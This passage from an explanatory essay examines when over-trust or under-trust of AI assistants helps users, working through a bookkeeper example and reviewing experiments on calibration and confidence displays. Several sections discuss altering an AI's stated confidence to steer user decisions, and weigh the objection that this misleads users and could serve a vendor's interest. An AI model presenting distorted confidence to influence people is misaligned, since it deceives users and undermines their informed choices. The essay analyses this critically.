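In the jobs with large penalties, the user with the stuck threshold does better with the false belief. This is an exception to the argument for calibrated trust, because she doesn't choose what is best given her beliefs. But she does only as well as the user with an accurate belief and the right threshold. In the third job, where both errors cost the same, the false belief loses her £7,000. She can learn to set a different threshold for each job, but she is likely to carry a low opinion of the assistant from one job to the next.

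### Whether people have such biases

It is unclear how often people hold false beliefs of this useful kind. In 2009, McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake, rather than merely cautious ways of acting. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions (people's inflated views of their own qualities, control and prospects) qualified. Anneli Jefferson disputes even this, arguing that error management theory fits the data on unrealistic optimism poorly and that some evidence contradicts it. Inflated views of oneself also give little reason to think that an overly low view of a machine would be useful.

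Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), tried to separate the effects of costs and beliefs with a model and an experiment. They illustrate the effect of costs with a gamble that has a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing one dollar. A person who knows the exact odds should take it, although she will almost always lose. In the experiment, people did make more errors with small losses to avoid errors with large ones. A prime, a cue meant to activate people's supposed tendency to see someone's intentions behind events, had no detectable effect on their choices.

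A single prime that didn't work is weak evidence that the bias doesn't exist. Another possible explanation, based on the model, is that people with moderately biased beliefs still learn roughly the right thing. For example, suppose people think that 10% of the signals they get in safe conditions are false alarms, when 20% are. In safe conditions, the probability they assign to being in danger rises on average while it is below one in eight and falls on average when it is above that. Likewise, a biased user who sees plenty of an AI's results could end up only somewhat too suspicious of it.

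### What this means for people who use AI

Most of the reasons that Johnson and colleagues give for biased beliefs concern limits on what natural selection could build, and those limits don't apply to a bookkeeper deciding how to use an assistant. She can write down that she will claim a deduction only if she is at least 90% sure, and set a different threshold for expense categories. Her firm can build these thresholds into its software. Speed is a better reason, since she may not have time to weigh the consequences of every suggestion. But a simple rule, such as rejecting any deduction with a large penalty unless official guidance supports it, is just as fast and doesn't require her to believe anything false.

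Some people may still act on their beliefs without thinking about the stakes, so a 15% chance of error may seem small to them even when the penalty is large. A lower opinion of the assistant would protect them, but someone has to choose how much lower. To arrive at 39%, that person would need to know the true reliability and the costs, and could then just tell the user to reject the suggestions. An employer could exaggerate the assistant's failings instead, but staff who later saw that it was right 85% of the time might ignore the employer's next warning, and they would still have the wrong threshold.

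People also can't count on a natural wariness of AI to be the right strength. Johnson and colleagues warn that biases suited to ancestral conditions may do harm in modern ones, where the consequences and probabilities of errors have changed. The safer error also differs from one AI system to another. Suppose an AI flags payments as possible fraud, investigating a false alarm costs £100, and ignoring a real fraud costs £9,000. The decision threshold is then a 1.1% chance of fraud. If only one flag in ten is right, the bookkeeper should still investigate them all, because that wastes £9,000 of work per 100 flags, while ignoring them would lose £90,000. Following the AI avoids the more expensive error here, so under-trust would put her at risk. But she doesn't need to over-trust it, because she can know that 90% of its alarms are false and still investigate each one.

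### An error rate of 1% or 10%

Caution can also look like under-trust when the user doesn't know how reliable the AI is. Suppose a new assistant drafts the bookkeeper's financial reports, and she thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The checking formula used earlier, with the same figures, gives a checking time of 0.8 minutes per draft if the rate is 1% and 12.3 minutes if it is 10%. The average, 6.6 minutes, is the best checking time for an error rate of 3.2%. This seems a reasonable compromise, since 3.2% is the geometric midpoint of the two rates, about three times the lower and a third of the higher.

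But she does better by checking for 9.4 minutes, the best time for an error rate of 5.5%, her ordinary average. Only her average estimate of the error rate matters here, for the same reason as in the earlier audit. The table shows how much she loses compared with someone who knows the true rate.

| Checking time per draft | Minutes lost if the rate is 1% | Minutes lost if the rate is 10% | Average |
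|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 minutes | 2.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 9.4 minutes | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Checking for longer wastes time if the assistant is good, but saves even more time if it is poor. Lijo's advice to be "wrong in the paranoid direction" relies on this asymmetry, but here the user isn't wrong to estimate that 5.5% of drafts contain an error. That would be the average across many such assistants, half with a 1% error rate and half with a 10% rate. An observer may still say that she overestimated the rate more than fivefold if this assistant's true rate turns out to be 1%. Raising her estimate again, to 10% for safety, would make her check for too long.

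She should also revise her estimate as results come in. If she thoroughly checks ten drafts and finds no errors, the chance that she has the better assistant rises from 50% to 72%. Her average estimate falls to 3.5%, and the best checking time falls to about seven minutes. If she kept her estimate at 5.5%, she would be under-trusting the assistant.

### Five right answers in a row

The same kind of caution is reasonable when a user has seen only a few results. Suppose the bookkeeper tries a new assistant for tax deductions and its first five suggestions are all right. An assistant that is right only 70% of the time would also get the first five right about one time in six. If she initially considered every level of reliability equally likely, the formula used earlier for clean drafts gives a 1/7 chance of an error, so she should estimate the assistant's reliability at about 86%. That is below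 the 90% threshold for deductions with a £900 penalty, so she should reject the sixth suggestion. She should start accepting suggestions only after nine right answers in a row, when her estimate reaches 91%. Until then, she can track the assistant's accuracy by looking up the rules for each suggestion after she has made her decision.

Statisticians would call her estimate biased. A method of estimation is unbiased if its results, over many samples from the same AI, average out to that AI's true reliability. The plain share of right answers is unbiased. If many users each tried five suggestions from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, their shares would average 90%. The bookkeeper's method would average only 79%, because it pulls every result towards 50%.

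The bookkeeper doesn't know an assistant's true reliability and has seen only one set of results, so calibrated trust matches how often assistants with those results will be right next time. If assistants' reliability is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those that get their first five answers right will get the sixth right 86% of the time. Someone who estimated their reliability at 100%, matching their record, would be using an unbiased method but would over-trust them.

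How far below 100% her estimate should be depends on what she knew beforehand. An even spread is too pessimistic for a product that many other firms have already tested. If similar assistants are right about 95% of the time, and she gives that as much weight as 20 results of her own, five right answers raise her estimate to 96% and she should accept the next suggestion. If she knew this and still estimated 86%, she would be under-trusting the assistant, and her clients would miss worthwhile deductions.

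She can also be too cautious by treating the worst plausible error rate as her best guess. Suppose she has thoroughly checked five of a new assistant's draft financial reports and found no errors. At 95% confidence, she can rule out only error rates above about 45%. But if she began by treating every error rate as equally likely, her average estimate is now 14%, for which the best checking time is about 14 minutes per draft. If she plans for 45%, she will check each draft for 20 minutes and lose a net average of 2.3 minutes per draft. If she takes the five clean drafts as proof that the assistant never makes errors, she will stop checking and lose an average of more than an hour per draft.

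## When wrong trust offsets another mistake

Underestimating an AI system can protect a user who accepts its suggestions too quickly. Any two mistakes with opposite effects can offset each other like this, so correcting only one may make the results worse. Economists call this general problem the theory of the second best. A false belief about an AI can therefore lead to better results than a true one, but only while the other mistake remains.

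### Two estimates of a tax bill

Suppose the bookkeeper estimates how much tax a client will owe, and the AI makes its own estimate. Each is typically off by £1,000, and their errors are independent. She starts from her own figure and moves some fraction w of the way towards the AI's, so w is the weight she gives the AI. If the variance (average squared error) of either estimate alone counts as 1, the variance of the combined estimate is

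w² + (1 − w)² = 0.5 + 2(w − 0.5)².

The best weight is therefore 0.5. But suppose she moves only five-eighths as far from her own figure as she thinks she should. If her trust is accurate, she thinks the right weight is 0.5 and applies 0.31. If she believes the AI's typical error is only £500, she thinks the right weight is 0.8 and applies 0.5.

| Weight she thinks is right | How far she moves | Weight she applies | Error variance | Typical error |
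|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate trust) | Five-eighths of the way | 0.31 | 0.57 | £755 |
| 0.8 (over-trust) | Five-eighths of the way | 0.5 | 0.50 | £707 |
| 0.5 (accurate trust) | All the way | 0.5 | 0.50 | £707 |
| 0.8 (over-trust) | All the way | 0.8 | 0.68 | £825 |

Over-trust makes her more accurate while she has this habit, so learning the AI's true accuracy would make her worse off. But if she dropped the habit, accurate trust would serve her just as well.

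The over-trust also has to roughly match the strength of the habit. Believing that the right weight is 0.8 helps her only if she moves less than about 77% as far as she thinks she should. If half the people in her firm had the habit and half didn't, giving them all this false belief would raise the average variance from 0.54 to 0.59. The belief would help on average only if more than about 72% of them had the habit.

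### Counting the same evidence twice

With some mistakes, under-trust helps instead. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker with correlation neglect, which means she doesn't notice how much of the AI's evidence she already has.

Suppose the bookkeeper judges whether an expense is deductible from ten equally informative facts and is right 76% of the time. The AI has only three of those facts and is right 65% of the time. It reports its answer and how strongly its evidence supports it, which gives her no new information. If she treats the report as an independent second opinion, she counts those three facts twice, and her accuracy falls to 74.8% by the paper's formula. If she wrongly believed that the AI did no better than a coin toss, she would ignore it and stay at 76%.

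Under-trust isn't always the right remedy for double counting. When the AI has more evidence than the worker, the formula implies that she should give its evidence more weight, relative to her own, than she would if the two were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that an informative AI signal can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

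Kong and colleagues define "trust" as the weight a worker gives the AI's evidence, not her belief about its accuracy, so their finding that "undertrust" can help applies only to reliance. They estimated this weight from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two AI models. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would. In a simulation, giving the AI its proper weight added about 2.6 points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing with the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b. So under-weighting the AI can help in theory, but it didn't noticeably help these people.

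### Making advice look more confident

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether advice helps people more when it looks more confident than it should. The four tasks had 32 two-choice questions each. Participants identified the period of a painting, the US city in a photo, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census data. They first marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the advice on the same scale and could move their marker. They weren't told whether they or the advice had been right.

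The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants who had answered without help. Its stated confidence was roughly calibrated, differing from its accuracy by about seven percentage points on average.

To model how people use advice, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected answers from 246 US participants, who changed their response about half the time. The researchers then trained two small neural networks on these answers. One predicted whether a person would respond to the advice, and the other predicted how far the person's answer would shift if so. The inputs included the person's initial confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the two agreed, and details such as age and education.

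The researchers then used this model to choose how to alter the stated confidence. If c is the stated confidence in the recommended answer, its log-odds are L = ln(c/(1 − c)). The altered display showed the confidence whose log-odds were

αL + β.

The recommended answer stayed the same. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 would leave the stated confidence unchanged, while setting both to 1 would raise it to at least 73% in every case. The researchers chose the values that gave the best final answers in the model, with extra penalties for confident mistakes. The resulting display made even the least certain advice look fairly confident and raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in simulation.

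They then tested the display on 50 new US participants per task, randomly assigning each person to see either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved more with the altered version on nearly all tasks. In a further test with 50 UK participants per task, the altered version raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings, 1.7 on cities, and 5.2 overall. With the US and UK results combined, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

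The data from the first participants, who saw unaltered advice, suggest why exaggeration helped.

| Task | Person alone | Person with unaltered advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On every task, people would have done better by always following the advice, so almost anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. The US gains were larger for paintings and cities, where people's accuracy was furthest below that of the advice. In a follow-up with 100 people on the painting task, showing the same very high confidence for every answer raised accuracy about as much as the fitted display did, even though it gave no information about which answers were doubtful. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, but the result suggests that exaggeration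 worked by getting people to follow the advice more often rather than by helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Overstated confidence is not over-trust

The experiment changed the advice's stated confidence but didn't measure how reliable participants thought each piece of advice was. It therefore doesn't show that their trust became too high, or that excessive trust helped them. Exaggerating the stated confidence may even have made their trust more accurate.

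If people read a stated 90% as 80%, a display that shows 90% when the true probability is 80% would give them the right belief. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) built this kind of correction from prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. When they tested it on rain forecasts and loan decisions, people's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with the corrected figures than with calibrated ones, but their reported trust didn't differ. This fits the idea that people can get the true probability from a false number, although people who follow predictions more closely don't necessarily make better decisions.

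Participants may also have started with too low an opinion of the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues told them it was about 80% accurate, but it was right on about 90% of the paintings and 87% of the city photos. Overstating the advice's confidence may have partly made up for this.

Another possibility is that participants overrated their own answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse a person who follows advice only if its stated confidence is more than ten percentage points above her own. Suppose the bookkeeper knows she is right 75% of the time on expenses of a certain kind, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI accurately reports 80%, she keeps her own answers. If it reports 90%, she follows it and her accuracy rises to 80%.

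Adding ten points to the AI's reported confidence exactly offsets her bias, but adding 20 can make her less accurate. On expenses where the AI is right only 70% of the time, it would then also report 90% confidence, so she would follow it and lose five points of accuracy. An equally accurate colleague without this bias would lose five points on these expenses even if the AI added only ten.

### Experiments where overstated confidence did harm

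Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that an AI's overstated confidence made people less accurate. Participants had to choose which of three US cities a photo showed. On their own, they were right 65.1% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third, with 42 people in each group.

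| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was too high, people accepted more of its wrong advice, and when it was too low, they rejected more of its correct advice. Only about a quarter of people in either group noticed that the confidence was off.

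These results differ from those of Vodrahalli and colleagues mainly because Li and colleagues' participants had less to gain from following the AI more. Always following it would have raised their accuracy by only about five points. They gained 11.9 points with calibrated confidence, so they were already fairly good at choosing when to follow the AI, and exaggerating its confidence interfered with that choice. But in Vodrahalli and colleagues' painting task, people who saw unaltered advice still scored almost 15 points below the advice itself. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their exaggeration to how people had behaved, while Li and colleagues raised the average confidence by ten points without checking whether people were making a mistake that this would offset.

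Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported a larger difference in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers came with high confidence and wrong ones with low, but by only two points when the labels were reversed.

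Fregosi and colleagues present this as a warning against deliberately distorting confidence, but in their puzzles with miscalibrated advice, the AI gave high confidence to wrong answers and low confidence to right ones. Anyone who took those labels at face value was therefore worse at telling good advice from bad. By contrast, an AI that exaggerates by adding ten points to every figure is still more confident about its better answers. The study also compared different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. It is good evidence that confidence in wrong answers does harm, but it provides little evidence about an AI that is somewhat too confident throughout.

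### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers another explanation for why people sometimes do better when an AI's confidence is uncalibrated. The AI's confidence can be right on average but wrong once the user takes her own information into account. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the same point about any two forecasters, whose probabilities can each be calibrated alone but generally are not once the other's forecast is known.

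Suppose the AI suggests 200 deductions, and accepting a wrong one is as bad as rejecting a right one. The bookkeeper finds some plausible and others doubtful, partly because she has information about her clients that the AI lacks.

| AI's stated confidence | Her own view | Suggestions | Share that are right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 60% | Accept |
| 60% | Plausible | 50 | 60% | Accept |
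| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 40% | Reject |
| 80% | Plausible | 80 | 90% | Accept |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of its 100 suggestions at 60% confidence are right, as are 80 of its 100 at 80%. The bookkeeper would do best to accept doubtful suggestions when the AI is 60% confident and reject them when it is 80% confident, which would give her 144 right choices. But if she follows the sensible-looking rule that higher confidence never makes a suggestion less acceptable, her best option is to accept everything, which gives her 140.

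Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated but no such rule gives the best results. They propose "human-aligned" confidence, which avoids giving the user these contradictory signals. One way to produce it is to calibrate the AI's figures separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would then show 40% instead of 80% when she was doubtful, and 90% when she found the suggestion plausible.

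Offsetting another mistake doesn't make over-trust or under-trust useful. The bookkeeper would reject doubtful suggestions at 80% confidence if she knew they were right only 40% of the time, so she needs a more detailed true belief.

They first tested the idea on data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected. People with advice did better than the advice alone in only one of the four tasks, the cities task, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with their own. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution about these conclusions.

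*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) gives stronger evidence from a later experiment, in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. An AI then gave the chance of red, and players could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in each of the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment with the players' confidence by biasing which cards the players saw. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Adjusting the AI's confidence to improve alignment in the worst-aligned group helped by only about two points.

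### What happens when users learn

An exaggerated display of confidence may stop working once users see how often the AI is right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were right. Each person made 50 judgments, with feedback after each. The AI's calibration differed across four groups.

| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first ten judgments | Accuracy in the last ten |
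|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People soon learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low, but many never adapted when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% of people got 60% or fewer of their later judgments right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. This is a reason to treat the reversed labels in the puzzle study as a different problem from exaggeration.

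Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which the log-odds that a person assigns to the AI being right are

b + w × (log-odds of the stated confidence).

Here b is her baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to the AI's confidence. After each answer, she adjusts both in proportion to the error in her estimate. She can learn to completely undo Vodrahalli and colleagues' alteration. If the display shows αL + β, she recovers the original log-odds L by settling on w = 1/α and b = −β/α.

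Whether feedback about the AI removes the benefit of exaggeration depends on the mistake the exaggeration was offsetting. If she used to read the AI's figures as lower than they were, feedback corrects that too, and she no longer needs the exaggeration. If she overvalues her own answers, feedback about the AI may leave that bias in place. If it does, she recognizes the exaggeration and goes back to ignoring good advice.

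People may learn more slowly in practice than the participants did. The participants got immediate feedback, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. They also had no useful information of their own, because they were asked which colour had the most dots when every colour had the same number. A bookkeeper who hears about errors months later, if at all, could keep believing an exaggerated confidence display for much longer.

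Telling people about the problem may not be enough either. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with an overconfident AI now recognised the problem. They accepted less wrong advice than people who hadn't been told, but they also rejected more right advice, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, barely different from the earlier 7.2. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. So a developer can't count on users who learn that an AI's confidence is exaggerated to correct for only the exaggeration.

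### Misleading users for their own good

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead people, and say that their method isn't ready for practical use. One objection is that users haven't agreed to be misled. Someone who asks how likely an answer is to be right wants the actual probability, not a number chosen to produce the decision a developer prefers. She may also need the probability for another decision, such as how much money to set aside in case the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues add that the same technique could steer people into choices that harm them and benefit someone else. A vendor that profits from heavy use, for example, would have an obvious incentive to conclude that its customers should rely on the system more.

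A developer can reply that a number is honest if it gives people the right idea. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest seeing the altered confidence as a nudge that helps people understand the figure. If everyone read 90% as 80%, showing an accurate 80% would leave them all with a false belief.

This defence is reasonable when the exaggeration corrects a misreading, but not when it offsets a user's high opinion of her own answers, because then it works by giving her a false belief about the AI. Even in the first case, the defence is weaker when people differ, because a display that corrects one person's misreading misleads another who reads the figures properly. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that a perfect model of each individual would solve this, but acknowledge that nobody has one.

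Software can also provide this benefit without deceiving anyone. If the bookkeeper is right 75% of the time on some kind of expense and the AI is right 80% of the time, the software can recommend the AI's answer and show both figures. It can also help her correct her estimate of her own accuracy. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of people's confidence in their own answers, feedback on those answers made their self-confidence more appropriate without making the system less pleasant to use, though it took extra time.

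## When trusting changes the result

In the cases so far, the bookkeeper's trust affected only how she used the AI's answers. It didn't change the AI's reliability or her own ability. But people often respond to being trusted, and someone who expects help may work with more energy or less anxiety. Trust can therefore change how well either party performs, which contradicts the premise that trust affects results only through choices.

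When trust affects accuracy, changing the trust also changes the accuracy it has to match. Suppose the bookkeeper hires a trainee whose accuracy depends on how much he thinks she trusts him. He gets 60% of his work right if she doesn't trust him at all and 90% if she trusts him completely. If b is her belief about his accuracy, his actual accuracy is 0.6 + 0.3b. When she believes he is 70% accurate, he reaches 81%, so she under-trusts him. Her belief matches his accuracy only at about 86%. If she believes he is always right, she over-trusts him by ten percentage points, but he gets 90% of his work right, compared with about 86% under calibrated trust.

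In 1960 H. J. N. Horsburgh used the term "therapeutic trust" for trust intended to make another person more trustworthy. Victoria McGeer has since argued that such trust draws on hope rather than evidence alone, and that it can work because people want to live up to a good opinion of them.

Therapeutic trust doesn't have to involve a false belief. The trainee responds to what he sees, such as the bookkeeper giving him an important client's accounts and not watching him work. She can do both while privately expecting him to be right 90% of the time. He then does as well as he can, and her belief is accurate. A false belief helps her only if he would notice her private doubts and do worse because of them. That may well happen between people who work closely together, so it is a possible exception to the argument for calibrated trust, but it requires a partner who can sense what she believes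 and cares about it.

### The multi-arm trust game

*Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (Collins and Juvina, 2021) makes the most direct case that people sometimes need to trust too much or too little. In the study, 44 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played 120 rounds of a "multi-arm trust game". In each round, the participant received 40 points and divided them among herself and three partners. Any points she sent to a partner quadrupled, and the partner returned a share. If a partner was unavailable that round, she got back the points she had sent to that partner.

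The partners were all computer scripts, but Collins and Juvina told half the participants that they were playing with people and the other half that they were playing with algorithms. One partner was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the third in about one round in six. For the first 70 rounds, all three returned 75% of the quadrupled points, so a participant got back three points for each one she sent. After that they returned an average of 25%, so on average she got back only what she sent.

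During the first 70 rounds, participants sent more and more to the partner who was always available and less and less to the other two. When the returns fell, they sharply cut what they sent to that partner and temporarily sent more to the others. Collins and Juvina interpret the early pattern as under-trust of the less available partners, since all three were equally generous. They interpret the later increase as over-trust, an attempt to build a relationship with partners whom participants had previously distrusted.

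In both interpretations, the points people sent measure their trust. But someone who knew exactly how generous each partner was would also have favoured the one who was always available. The table shows how many points she could expect to have after sending all 40 to one partner.

| Partner is available | Rounds 1–70 | Rounds 71–120 |
|---|---|---|
| In every round | 120 | 40 |
| In one round in three | 67 | 40 |
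| In one round in six | 53 | 40 |

The later shift doesn't require over-trust either. A participant who saw the first partner's returns fall had no evidence yet that the other two had changed. If she expected them to triple her points, as they had when last available, she could expect 67 or 53 points from them and only 40 from the first partner, so switching made sense. Her belief was out of date, but it matched the evidence she had. This would also explain why participants shifted their points within about three rounds, often before they could have seen how the less available partners now behaved. Collins and Juvina think this speed shows that people's trust in one partner depends partly on how the others behave.

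Participants also reported their trust in a questionnaire after the game, which is better evidence of what they believed. Their average score was 3.58 for the partner who was always available, 2.90 for the one available every third round and 2.76 for the one available every sixth. So they did seem to trust the less available partners less, but they also had much less experience with them. In the first 70 rounds, they could have dealt with the least available partner only about 12 times. Someone might reasonably rate a partner lower after 12 good results than after 70. They might also consider a partner who is rarely available less dependable, which is accurate.

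A more basic problem for the title's claim is that the scripts couldn't respond to trust. Collins and Juvina acknowledge that the partners never rewarded participants' attempts to build trust. In the last 50 rounds, participants neither gained nor lost on average by sending points. The study therefore gives some evidence that people turn to less familiar partners when a familiar one disappoints them, but it can't show that they do better this way than they would with calibrated trust.

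The sample was also small. Collins and Juvina grouped participants by how the total they sent changed over the game, then excluded the smallest group in each condition because their data looked erratic. Removing these eleven people should have left 33, although the statistics reported for the main analysis imply about 28. Excluding people for the behaviour under study can also make the remaining pattern look cleaner than it is. Whether participants thought they were playing with people or algorithms made almost no difference. Their allocations fell slightly faster in the last 50 rounds when they thought the partners were human, but Collins and Juvina doubt that this effect is robust.

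### A model with two kinds of trust

Collins and Juvina also built a computer model of how people play the game. For each partner, the model keeps a trust score and a "trust-invest" score, which measures how much the player needs to establish trust. When trust is high, the model learns to choose whatever increases the two players' combined points. When both scores are low, it learns to stop sending points. When trust is low but trust-invest is high, it learns to choose whatever benefits the partner, which means giving up points now for a chance of cooperation later.

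*Can Miscalibrated Trust in an Imperfect AI System Be Useful?* compares the full model with simpler versions. In the table, the correlation measures how closely each version's predictions followed the rise and fall of participants' allocations, and the error is the typical gap between the two, in points.

| Model | Correlation, rounds 1–70 | Correlation, rounds 71–120 | Error, rounds 71–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
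| Both scores | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Trust score only | 0.97 | 0.61 | 1.32 |
| Neither score | 0.97 | 0.41 | 4.37 |

All three versions did about equally well until the returns changed, and then the full model did best. But Collins and Juvina adjusted the model's settings to fit the same data, and a model with more parts can usually fit data better. They also didn't compare it with a simple player who expects each partner to behave as it last did. The full model's reported error of 0.14 over all 120 rounds looks wrong, because its errors for the two parts of the game were 0.51 and 1.05, and an overall error calculated in the same way must lie between them. Even a perfect fit would show only how people choose, not whether their choices benefited them.

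### Escaping mutual distrust

Collins and Juvina reply that extending trust would work with partners who can respond. Their main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting. Players can get stuck defecting against each other, which gives each more and more evidence that the other is untrustworthy, so calibrated trust should be very low. Yet some pairs escape because one player takes the risk of cooperating and the other eventually follows. An earlier model by Juvina and colleagues accounts for such escapes, and Collins and Juvina call the first cooperative move temporary over-trust.

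Suppose each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing while the other gets five. With 20 rounds left, a player who expects mutual defection to continue will get 20 points. She could instead cooperate for two rounds to see whether the other player follows. If he doesn't, she goes back to defecting and has lost two points. If he starts cooperating in the second round and continues for as long as she does, she gets 57 points, a gain of 37. If the chance that he responds is q, trying is worthwhile when

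37q > 2(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 5%.

So a player who thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will keep defecting should still try cooperating, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Her belief can be entirely accurate. Cooperating here resembles trying an unfamiliar AI to learn how reliable it is, except that her move may change how the other player behaves. Collins and Juvina can call her move over-trust because they use "trust" partly to mean willingness to take a risk. If trust is a belief about what the other player will do, the example shows that cooperation can be worthwhile when trust is low. A false belief would help only a player who ignored later rounds when deciding whether to cooperate.

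Collins and Juvina also point to studies in which people with higher cognitive ability trusted others more. They argue that if trusting a partner didn't affect his trustworthiness, more able people's trust should be more accurate, but not higher. They conclude that able people make their partners trustworthy by trusting them. This is plausible, although able people might simply choose more trustworthy partners. Either way, their partners are more trustworthy, so their higher trust may be accurate.

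### AI systems that respond to trust

Most AI systems don't respond to a user's trust the way a trainee or an opponent might. If two bookkeepers give the same assistant the same receipts and instructions, it will be equally reliable for both, even if only one of them trusts it. But the difference in trust may lead them to use it differently, which can affect how well it works.

Some assistants adapt to their users by storing corrections and preferences. Suppose an assistant starts out 70% accurate and reaches 90% after a bookkeeper has corrected its errors on 50 tasks. Working by hand, she gets 80% right, or 160 of 200 tasks. If she uses the assistant's answers and corrects its errors only afterwards to teach it, she gets 35 right in the first 50 tasks and 135 in the other 150, for a total of 170. She would not use it if she thought it would stay at 70%. If she wrongly thought it was already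 90% accurate, she would use it but might see no need to correct it. Without corrections it would stay at 70%, and she would get only 140 right.

Learning to use a tool is a similar investment. A user who expects an assistant to be valuable may spend a week writing instructions and finding out which tasks suit it, and then get better results than a sceptic who gives up after one vague request. In both cases, a calibrated user can make the same investment, because accurate trust includes expecting the right amount of improvement from practice. She should also count any skill she loses by doing less of the work herself.

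An AI agent that acts for someone else may respond to trust more directly. A supplier could program its agent to offer better terms to customers who pay early, so a firm that risks paying first would gain. But the agent would be responding to the payment, which the firm could make with an accurate view of the risk. A false belief would work better than an accurate one only if the agent could detect a customer's doubts, for example from the tone of the customer's messages, and treated the customer worse because of them.

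### When confidence improves performance

A user can choose to invest time in a tool or pay a supplier early, but she can't easily choose to be calm. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) proves that if confidence improves performance, somewhat overestimating one's chances can give better results than judging them accurately.

They consider a lawyer who repeatedly decides whether to take a case. If she remembers losing often, she becomes anxious and argues less convincingly. Her chance of winning is therefore the chance she would have if fully confident, multiplied by a factor that rises with the share of past cases she remembers winning. She also dismisses a share g of her losses as flukes and forgets them. If she really wins a share w of her cases, the share she remembers winning settles in the long run at

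w / (w + (1 − g)(1 − w)).

She remembers her record accurately when g is zero and overestimates it when g is higher. When she overestimates it, she takes some cases she should have turned down, but she argues better in all the cases she takes.

The same reasoning could apply to the bookkeeper's confidence in what she can do with an AI. Suppose clients offer her difficult jobs to do with its help. She earns £100 if she succeeds and nothing if she fails. Each job would take time she could spend on other work, which is equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100. She knows that amount when she decides whether to take the job. Her real chance of success is 40% plus a fifth of the chance she believes she has.

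| Chance of success she believes she has | Real chance | Average gain per job offered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | 50% | £12.50 |
| 67% | 53% | £13.33 |
| 83% | 57% | £12.50 |
| 100% | 60% | £10.00 |

She does best by believing 67%, which she would reach by dismissing about 43% of her failures as flukes. If her belief is 0.5 + d, her gain compared with an accurate belief is

10d − 30d²

pounds per job offered. The first part comes from performing better in the jobs she would have taken anyway, and grows in proportion to d. The second part mostly reflects the extra jobs that she shouldn't have taken. It is tiny when d is small, because there are few such jobs and each is only slightly worse than her other work. That is why Compte and Postlewaite can prove that some optimism always helps in their model when confidence improves performance. If it had no effect and her real chance stayed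 at 50%, she would simply lose 50d² pounds.

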